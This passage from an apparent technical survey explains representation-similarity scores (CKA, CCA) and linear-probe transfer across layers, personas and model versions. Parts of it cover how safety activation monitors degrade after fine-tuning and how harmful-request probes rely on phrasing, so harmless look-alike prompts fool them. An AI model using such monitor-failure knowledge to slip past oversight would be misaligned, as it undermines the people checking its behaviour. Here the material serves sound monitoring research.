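CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. This is the linear version, which most studies use. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity between texts, but *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) found that the most common alternative gave similar results in most experiments.

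### Two weightings of the same correlations

Kornblith and colleagues also showed how closely the two scores are related. Let *rᵢⱼ* be the correlation, across texts, between the scores on component *i* of *X* and component *j* of *Y*. Let *λᵢ* and *μⱼ* be the variances of these components. Then

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\, r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

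CCA counts every pair of components equally. In CKA, a pair with a variance of 100 in each table counts 10,000 times as much as a pair with a variance of 1.

The weighting also determines which changes to the activations leave a score the same.

| Change to the activations | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the same vector to every activation | same | same | same | same |
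| Multiplying all coordinates by one number | same | same | same | same |
| Rotating or reflecting | same | same | can change | same |
| Any other invertible linear map | same | same only if it keeps the same components | can change | can change |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not stay the same under every invertible map. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large components, so the relative variance of directions seems meaningful, and CCA discards it. Their argument concerns whole representations, but measuring the stability of a single concept direction requires a score that also changes under rotation.

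### Perfect scores for a concept that moved or vanished

Suppose that *Y* = *XQ*, where *Q* is a rotation. The similarities between texts do not change, because

$$YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

Suppose *Y* = *XQ*, where *Q* is a rotation. CKA equals 1 because the similarities between examples are identical in *X* and *Y*. CCA also equals 1 because every readout of *X* is available in *Y*, since the weights *Q*ᵀ*w* on *Y* give the same values as the weights *w* on *X*. PWCCA is a weighted average of the CCA correlations, which are all 1, so it equals 1 too. But a mean-difference direction *v* becomes *Q*ᵀ*v*, which can be perpendicular to *v* in any space with at least two dimensions. A fitted map between the layers could recover *Q*, but these scores contain no information about it.

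The second problem is specific to CKA. Take four reviews: a positive and a negative one of a film, and a positive and a negative one of a restaurant. The first coordinate of the activation is 10 for films and −10 for restaurants. The second is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. Topic then has a variance of 100, sentiment has a variance of 1, and the sentiment direction is (0, 1). If a later layer deletes the second coordinate, CKA between the layers is

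$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2}} = 0.99995$$

The table compares this with other changes. The "unrelated feature" is 1 for positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, and −1 for negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews, so it is uncorrelated with both topic and sentiment.

| Change between the layers | CKA | Mean squared CCA | Sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|---|
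| Rotation by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | turned by 90 degrees |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.99995 | 1 | gone |
| Sentiment replaced by the unrelated feature | 0.9999 | 0.5 | gone |
| Topic replaced by 10 times the unrelated feature | 0.0001 | 0.5 | unchanged |

In the last row, CKA falls almost to 0 although the sentiment direction does not change. CCA is 0.5 in both of the last two rows, so it shows that half of the information survived but not which half. After the deletion, CCA is 1 because only one dimension remains to be matched. Dividing by the larger number of dimensions would give 0.5.

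For any set of deleted principal components, CKA between the original and the reduced activations is

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{deleted}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

Because the variances are squared, CKA depends mostly on the largest ones. If sentiment had a variance of 10 instead of 1, deleting it would still leave CKA at 0.995. When Raju (2026) removed only the leading component in *Geometric Stability*, CKA fell to 0.27, as it would if that component held about 93% of the sum of squared variances. Variance is even more concentrated in some layers of language models. Reblitz-Richardson measured a participation ratio of 1.0 at the content positions of Qwen2.5-7B, where CKA would compare little besides a single component.

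### Evidence from trained networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this weakness on BERT, a language model from 2018. They deleted principal components from the last layer's activations, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a probe could still classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the difference between the reduced and original activations exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

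| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at first, 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. CKA did not detect the loss of components until only about 23 of the layer's 768 were left. It had fallen before then, but by less than the difference between two training runs, which was the threshold for detection. A comparison within one model has no variation between runs, so it could detect smaller changes.

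PWCCA had a different weakness. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as closer to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of a model trained from a different initialization. A score that gives small components more weight detects their loss sooner, but it also picks up more chance differences from training. Over a larger set of tests, Ding and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance performed well most consistently. It doesn't change under rotation either, so it also fails to detect when a concept direction turns.

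More recent language models show the same dependence on a few components. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, computed the average CKA between each layer and its neighbours from last-token activations. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the activations changed most between layers 8 and 14 and little after layer 15. The researchers then ran CCA on only the top few principal components of each layer. With the top three, CCA rose and fell across layers much as CKA did, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 on four of five datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.94 on all five.

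The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca, a set of instructions, where the correlation was 0.41. Using the top four components raised it to 0.79. With the top ten, the match disappeared, at least on the one dataset for which the paper shows curves. The first component barely changed from layer to layer, so the drops in CKA mostly reflect changes in the second and third. A concept outside these components could change direction or vanish at layer 20 without a visible drop in CKA, and a drop at layer 12 does not mean that the concept changed there.

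Individual texts can dominate CKA as well. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when two sets of activations are identical except that one text moves far away in the second set. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\text{mean squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{\text{participation ratio}}$$

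where *x* is the text's original activation after centering. For a text of typical length among 1,000 texts with a participation ratio of 15, the limit is 0.004, although 999 of the activations are the same. The reverse also happens. If the same text is an extreme outlier in both tables, that text dominates both similarity matrices and CKA is close to 1 whatever the other texts do. Including sink tokens, such as the first token of an input, can therefore raise CKA between layers for reasons unrelated to any concept.

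Davari and colleagues also took an image classifier's last-layer activations for 10,000 images and shifted some of them as a group in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA fell to about 0, yet the same linear classifier got more than 90% of the images right in both versions. A probe can therefore still work after such a shift, but the difference between class means may change. If the shifted group is one of two classes, the whole shift is added to that difference and turns it towards the direction of the shift.

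Davari and colleagues also retrained the classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.4% after they maximised CKA between the first and last layers, 85.5% after they made all layers similar, and 85.4% after they made all layers dissimilar. They could make the chart of CKA between layers look like a Christmas tree with little loss of accuracy. The experiments show that a network's behaviour doesn't determine whether the CKA between its layers is high or low, though Davari and colleagues point out that many applications may never encounter such deliberate manipulations.

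### How high do unrelated activations score?

CCA needs many more texts than dimensions. With 500 texts and 4,096 coordinates, a readout of either table can reproduce any 500 values that average zero, so every canonical correlation is 1, even if both tables contain random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every score that stays the same under all invertible maps has this problem. With more texts than dimensions, two unrelated tables have an expected mean squared correlation of *q*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of texts and *q* is the larger table's number of dimensions. With 10,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.41. Keeping only 50 principal components per layer lowers it to 0.005.

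The chance value of CKA follows from the weighted sum above. If one shuffles the rows of *Y*, so that each text's activation in *X* is paired with another text's activation in *Y*, every *rᵢⱼ*² averages 1/(*n* − 1). Taking this factor out of the sum leaves only the variances:

$$E[\text{CKA}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}\cdot\frac{\sum_j\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} = \frac{\sqrt{PR_X\,PR_Y}}{n-1}$$

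Here *PR* is the participation ratio of each table. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) states this result, which is exact for the average over all shufflings. With 500 texts and a participation ratio of 15 at both layers, the chance value is 0.03. It would be about 0.89 if the activations spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed how misleading this can be in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of between 10 and 250,000 columns. According to an approximation they quote, the CKA expected by chance rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increases. They also compared image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity. For recordings from magnetic sensors, CKA was the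 same whether the images were in the right order or shuffled.

Much of this bias comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices. A text's similarity with itself is always positive and usually large, so the diagonals match even when the other entries don't. *Debiased CKA* uses an estimator that removes their contribution. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0 over random shufflings, with a standard deviation of about √2/*n*, or 0.003 for 500 texts. In the brain study, it was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered brain scans. Debiasing corrects only the chance value, so the score is still weighted by variance and still doesn't change when the activations are rotated.

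Having too few coordinates causes the opposite error. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, showed that CCA and CKA come out too low when researchers can record only some of a brain region's neurons, because the principal components of the sample differ from those of the whole population. This limit doesn't apply to language models, but a researcher who keeps only a random subset of coordinates to save computation would reintroduce it.

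### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score:

1. Shuffle the rows of *Y* and recompute the score. Repeat this many times; they used 200 shufflings in their simulations.
2. Find the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the observed score among them.
3. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*) for an observed score *s* above the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

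A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. As with cosines, researchers who report the highest of many scores should compare it with the highest score in each shuffled run, using the same shuffling for all layers. Otherwise, deeper models appear more similar only because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model on 1,024 captioned images. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. A local score, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, still had a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration. They conclude that models converge on which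 items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian view.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration itself can remove the trend. The chance value of CKA depends on the participation ratio, which differs between layers. The highest real score may therefore come from one pair of layers and the highest shuffled scores from another pair with a larger effective dimension. Suppose a small model has a top score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has a top score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.30. Calibration changes the top scores to 0.44 and 0.36, so the small model now scores higher.

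| Family of language models | Correlation of highest CKA with model size | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Debiased CKA, whose chance value is 0 at every layer, changed by at most 0.06. The evidence from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is limited because each has only three model sizes, and the choice of preprocessing can also reverse a trend. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, the correlation for CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 when the researchers stopped clipping extreme values before scaling the activations to equal length. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally. Comparisons between layers can avoid most of this dispute by using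 debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance.

Passing a shuffling test is little evidence that a concept is stable. The test only shows whether two tables are related at all, and tables from two layers of one model on the same texts nearly always are, because the layers share the residual stream.

### What the scores are good for

CKA works well for matching whole layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initializations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, the best match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where a good number of layers were matched correctly with every measure, and mean squared CCA was among the best.

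CKA can also locate the layers where a model's activations change most. Liu and colleagues found that the layers with the lowest CKA to their neighbours were usually the ones that mattered most in later fine-tuning. They replaced small groups of fine-tuned layers with the original ones and measured the increase in error. In five models that had already received some fine-tuning, the rank correlation between CKA and the error was −0.51 to −0.97. The relationship didn't hold in the base version of Llama-2-7B, where the correlation was between −0.31 and 0.15.

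Raju cites a result by Harvey and colleagues that CCA and CKA measure how well the best linear readouts of two layers agree on average over many possible tasks. This is why the scores suit comparisons of whole layers. Reading out a single concept is only one of those tasks, and the agreement on it can be far from the average.

### Restricting the comparison to one concept

The most direct way to restrict the comparison to one concept is to replace one of the tables with a single column. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of an image classifier with the network's output for one class at a time. The correlation rose at earlier layers for fire trucks than for dog breeds, and similar breeds had almost identical curves. For a concept in a language model, the column could hold the concept's labels. CCA then gives the highest correlation that any linear readout of the layer can reach with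 those labels, so computing it amounts to training a probe. As with any probe, the correlation has to be measured on texts not used to fit the readout.

If each table has one column, such as a sentiment probe's scores at one of two layers, CCA is the absolute correlation between the two columns and CKA is the square of that correlation. An ordinary correlation gives the same information and also preserves the sign.

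Matched pairs allow a broader comparison. If the two texts in each pair differ only in the concept, subtracting the pair's mean activation from both removes what they share. In the example with four reviews, this removes the topic, so CKA falls to 0 instead of staying at 0.9999 when the unrelated feature replaces sentiment. But the method works less well if the texts in a pair also differ in other ways. When 10 times the unrelated feature replaces the topic, CKA rises only to 0.01, because that feature differs within pairs and subtraction doesn't remove it.

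Both members of each pair should be kept as separate rows. If each row were instead the difference between a pair's members, CKA would subtract the mean difference, which is the concept direction itself, and compare only how pairs deviate from it. With both members kept, the concept can dominate the comparison even when the pairs are noisy. For example, suppose the shared direction accounts for 25% of the squared length of a typical pair's difference, which is within the range that Du and colleagues found for sentiment. If the rest is spread evenly over 50 dimensions, the shared direction accounts for 85% of the sum of squared variances.

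CKA reveals little about a concept with only two values. If the difference is the same vector in every pair, CKA is 1 between any two layers that separate the classes at all. CKA is more informative for concepts with many values. For instance, researchers can average the activations for each month and compute CKA on the twelve means to test whether two layers arrange the months similarly. However, chance values are high with so few rows. A circle has a participation ratio of 2, so two unrelated circles of twelve months have an expected CKA of 2/11, or about 0.18.

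Another option is to project the activations onto a subspace for the concept before computing CKA, as Park, Pyun and Jo did with their two nearly perpendicular subspaces. Different texts should be used to find the subspaces and to compute the score. All these restricted versions still don't change under rotation. They measure whether two layers order or group texts alike with respect to a concept, so a claim about the direction itself also requires cosine similarity.

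A deletion test shows whether a CKA score is evidence about a particular concept. The researcher removes the concept's subspace from one layer's activations, checks that a newly trained probe can no longer recover the concept, and recomputes CKA. If the score only falls from 0.900 to 0.899, the original score was no evidence that the concept had been preserved.

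## What does it show when a probe works at another layer or in another context?

The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every depth, so researchers can train a probe at layer 10 and run it unchanged at layer 20. If it still predicts the labels, the same readout works at both layers, even if a new probe trained at layer 20 would have quite different weights. But the probe may be picking up something that merely accompanies the concept at both layers. It can also fail at layer 20 even though the concept is still represented there.

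### The transfer matrix

A *transfer matrix* has one row for each setting where researchers train a probe and one column for each setting where they test it. The settings can be layers, token positions, datasets, personas or versions of a model. The diagonal shows how well each probe works on new texts in the setting where it was trained. The other cells show how well it transfers to other settings, usually with one of three scores.

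| Score | What it measures | Chance level | Changes that do not affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a fixed threshold | Share of texts the probe labels correctly, using the cut-off from training | 0.5 for balanced classes | Those that move no score across the cut-off |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one | 0.5 | Those that keep the scores in the same order |
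| Correlation | How closely the scores follow a numerical label | 0 | Adding a constant to all scores, or multiplying them by a positive number |

Some places are harder than others, so a drop from the diagonal to another cell in the same row may not be the probe's fault. A fairer reference is the score of a new probe trained at the target:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{transferred}} - S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

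Picking the best layer separately for each cell of a transfer table makes transfer look better than it would at any single layer. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains probes for difficulty in one language and tests them in others. It measures how much transfer performance drops at the layer that is best within a language, and how much performance within the language drops at the layer that is best for transfer.

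### How much does a rotation cost?

Suppose the two classes at the target are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and their means are *d′σ* apart.

1. The best probe points from one mean to the other. Its scores have a standard deviation of σ in each class, and the class averages are *d′σ* apart.
2. Take a random score from each class. The difference between them is normal, with mean *d′σ* and standard deviation √2σ. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
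3. A transferred probe at an angle *θ* to the best one registers only the part of the mean difference that lies along its own direction, *d′σ* cos *θ*. The spread is the same in every direction, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The table shows the result for a separation of 3, with balanced classes and a threshold halfway between them.

| Angle | Cosine | Separation | AUROC | Accuracy | Correlation with the label |
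|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.933 | 0.83 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.60 | 0.967 | 0.903 | 0.79 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A probe can therefore transfer well even when the cosine is modest. At 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5, it keeps half of the separation, but 63% of the above-chance accuracy and 74% of the above-chance AUROC, so a "share kept" is hard to interpret unless the score is named. A rotation is even harder to detect from accuracy or AUROC when the classes are well separated. With a separation of 6, a probe that is off by 60 degrees still has an AUROC of 0.983.

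Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the ordinary cosine can understate or overstate how similarly two probes separate the classes. Suppose the classes differ only in the first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.32. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, the second probe keeps more than 99.9% of the first probe's separation between the classes. If the standard deviation is 10, it keeps only 3%.

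Ying and colleagues prove a version of the rule that covers both cases. The share of the best available separation that a probe keeps equals its cosine with the target's Fisher discriminant, with dot products weighted by the within-class covariance at the target. They estimated the best available separation at more than 20 in every dataset they tested. A probe that kept 15% of a separation of 20 would still have an AUROC of 0.983. The true separations are probably smaller than the estimates, because the researchers made each estimate on the same texts they used to find the best direction.

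### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

In the example with a separation of 3, suppose every activation at the target shifts by the same vector, which raises all the probe's scores by three standard deviations. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.983. The mean-difference direction doesn't change either. But 93% of the negative texts now score above the old threshold, so accuracy falls from 0.933 to 0.533.

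Varshney compared such a shift with a weakening of the signal, in a simulation with 1,200 examples and 64 dimensions.

| Change at the target | AUROC | Accuracy with the old threshold | Accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 |
| Signal reduced to 0.6 of its size | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| Signal reduced to 0.3 of its size | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 |

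Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the shift, compared with 17% and 37% of the accuracy lost to the weaker signals. Varshney recommends telling the two problems apart by regressing the scores at the target on the original scores for the same texts. The slope is 1 for a pure shift and lower for a weaker signal. Varshney built these changes by hand, so the simulation does not show how often each occurs in practice.

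Fixed thresholds can fail badly on real data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, with at least 98.8% accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the same probes were right between 0% and 31% of the time. HarmBench contains no benign prompts, so this figure is the share of prompts flagged at one threshold, and it doesn't show whether the scores shifted or the probes stopped separating malicious prompts from benign ones. In one case, however, a probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but 10% of the harmless instructions in another dataset. A uniform shift in scores cannot explain this result, because it would not move harmless prompts ahead of harmful ones.

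### Reusing a probe on a successor model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, by Marios Tsatsos, tests whether a probe for harmful requests still works after the model is trained further. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a *distilled* model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its larger reasoning model R1.

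The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each test used types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data. The table gives the angles between the mean-difference directions of the base model and its successor.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Successor | Transferred probe | Successor's own probe | Angle |
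|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
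| | | instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. Some of the gains occurred because the concept was easier to decode from the successor models. For example, the probe from Qwen2.5-14B gained 0.027 on the instruction-tuned model, but its above-chance AUROC there was only 94% of that achieved by the model's own probe.

Tsatsos also converted each AUROC into a separation with the formula above. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, although the cosines of the angles were only 0.82 to 0.86. Part of the rotation may therefore lie in directions that the probe does not use. This evidence is weak because it comes from only four model families and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent pattern.

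To test whether distillation moved the safety direction in particular, Tsatsos computed 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions for all 35 arbitrary groupings of the prompts in three model families, and slightly less in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of about 30 degrees therefore seems common in distilled models rather than specific to harmfulness.

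The probes may not work equally well on the successors, even though the changes in AUROC were small. For the smallest distilled model, the 95% interval for the change extended to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the tests shared training data. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more frequent losses. Duan trained probes for four concepts on two chat models and reapplied them after twelve kinds of update, at six layers. Quantization had little effect, with median AUROC changes of −0.002 to −0.006. The median changes were −0.037 to −0.057 after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, or with a LoRA variant for quantized models. Between 43% and 54% of the probes tested after this fine-tuning lost at least 0.05 AUROC.

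Losses differed greatly between concepts. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separated safe requests from unsafe ones with similar wording. The second task used XSTest, so the choice of concept and test set could explain part of the contrast with Tsatsos's results. The two studies also used different token positions, prompt formats and training data, and no experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

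AUROC can also understate the practical damage, because it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor usually has to run at a threshold with few false alarms. Duan's harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Probes transfer between successive versions of a model only because the versions share coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two separately trained models with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates each. The average AUROC was 0.48, about chance, compared with 0.966 for probes tested on their own model. It rose to 0.94 when the paper described each activation relative to 300 shared anchors, so the information was present in both models but along different axes.

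### Is the probe reading the concept or the words?

A probe that detects the word "bomb" will transfer to any layer, dataset or model where harmful prompts mention bombs. So if the words alone predict the label, high transfer is weak evidence that the probe detects a concept. The usual check is a *text-only baseline*, a classifier given the prompt but not the activations.

On the malicious prompts that Wang and colleagues used, a classifier based on counts of single words and short phrases reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, which nearly matches the probes. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers also paraphrased the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified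 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned how people phrase malicious requests.

XSTest makes this shortcut harder to use because the same alarming words appear in both classes. On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that only sound harmful, the same text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The Llama probe's advantage over the text classifier shrank to 0.03.

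A probe's results also depend on which benign prompts are in the test set. When Tsatsos replaced the harmful-sounding benign prompts with ordinary instructions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged at most 3% of the ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts. Thresholds also did not transfer between datasets. A threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

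A stronger test keeps the text the same but changes the context so that the correct answer changes. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 500 harmful tasks and 500 benign counterparts, each with a response that carried out the task. By default, their preference probe scored the benign versions 4.52 points higher on average. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. A baseline probe, trained on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, scored the benign versions higher in both cases, by 3.23 points by default and 1.01 points with the evil character.

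The words of the conversation therefore do not easily explain the reversal. But the reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the assistant's response. For true and false statements, an instruction to lie also reversed the text-embedding baseline, so that baseline can pick up some effects of the context.

### Preferences across layers, positions and personas

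Gilg and colleagues also measured cosine similarity and transfer for every pair of 20 layers in Gemma. To measure transfer, they applied the probe from one layer to the activations of another and correlated its predictions with the model's preferences on new tasks. Transfer shows the same split between early and late layers as the cosines. Probes from about layer 26 onwards can replace one another with little loss, but probes from early layers transfer poorly to late ones. A probe trained at layer 2 still reaches a correlation of about 0.6 at its own layer, so the preference can be read at both depths, though with different weights.

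Within the late block, probes transfer better than the lowest cosines suggest. If the noise had the same variance in every direction, a probe's correlation would fall from 0.83 at its own layer to about 0.60 at a layer where the cosine is 0.5. But the correlations in this block stay close to those of probes tested at their own layers. This may be because the probes' weights differ mainly along directions in which the activations vary little. Correlation isn't affected by changes in the scale or mean of the scores, so these results don't show that one threshold would work at every layer.

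Token position made little difference near the end of the user's message. Probe correlation peaked at 0.825 (layer 32) at the marker that closes the message, and at 0.835 (layer 29) at the next token, which names the assistant's role. The cosine matrices for both positions showed the same early and late blocks. Averaging over the tokens of the task gave visibly worse probes. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction is essentially the same at all positions near the end of the message, but their cosine matrices compare only layers within the same position.

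A test with true and false statements gives better evidence of transfer across positions. The preference probe was trained at the end of the user's message. In Gemma, it separated true from false statements by about 1.9 standard deviations both at that position and at the end of the assistant's turn, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91 by the formula above.

Probes also transferred between personas better than their low cosine similarities would suggest. Transfer was often better one way than the other, which cosine similarity cannot reflect because it is symmetric. The median gap between the two directions of transfer was 0.19, and the largest, between the evil persona and the mathematician, was 0.45. The contrarian's probe transferred best although it predicted its own persona least accurately, while the slacker's probe transferred worst although it predicted its own persona most accurately.

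When a probe is transferred to a new persona, its predictions still partly reflect the preferences of the persona it came from. Across 30 pairs of personas, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the original persona's preferences and 0.43 with those of the persona under test. A probe can therefore score well above chance even if its predictions mostly reflect something other than the tested persona's preferences, so Gilg and colleagues compared each result with the correlation between the two personas' actual preferences. That correlation was −0.15 for the default assistant and the evil persona, but the assistant's probe still reached a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences.

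### What a failed transfer leaves open

When a probe stops working, the model may still encode the concept. In 42 of the cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. This shows that the information was still there but the old probes' weights no longer matched it.

Two contexts may share a direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for factual, logical, fictional, ethical and definitional truth transferred well to one another, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user expected false statements, so true ones counted as lies.

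A probe trained on that last dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which is well below chance and means it ranked them in roughly the reverse order. It had probably learned something about factual truth with the sign reversed, since true statements were the "lies" in its training data. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72.

One probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each, which Ying and colleagues interpret as evidence for a general truth direction. But a probe that sums separate directions, one for each kind of truth, could also work well on each dataset. For example, if one dataset uses only the first coordinate and another only the second, the probe (1, 1) works on both, although they share no truth direction. Testing the joint probe on a kind of truth left out of its training would help rule this out.

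Gilg and colleagues trained probes on different numbers of personas, keeping the training set at 2,000 tasks, and tested each probe on a persona it had not been trained on. The average correlation rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. This is stronger evidence that the personas share part of their readout, because a sum of persona-specific directions would not obviously predict a new persona better.

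## Can directions from different layers be compared directly?

Taking the cosine between a direction at layer 10 and one at layer 20 assumes that each coordinate has the same meaning at both depths. The residual stream makes this plausible, but training does not guarantee it. The alternative is to fit a map from one layer to the other, apply it to the first direction, and compare the result with the second.

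### What the residual stream preserves

Because each layer adds its output, Δ, to the residual stream, the mean-difference direction at layer 20 is the one at layer 10 plus the differences in what layers 11 to 20 add:

$$v_{20} = v_{10} + \sum_{\ell=11}^{20}\Big(\text{mean}(\Delta_\ell \mid \text{positive}) - \text{mean}(\Delta_\ell \mid \text{negative})\Big)$$

If these layers add the same vector on average to texts with and without the concept, the direction doesn't change. If the two average vectors differ by a vector that is perpendicular to $v_{10}$ and *r* times as long, the cosine between $v_{10}$ and $v_{20}$ is 1/√(1 + *r*²), which is 0.71 for *r* = 1 and 0.32 for *r* = 3.

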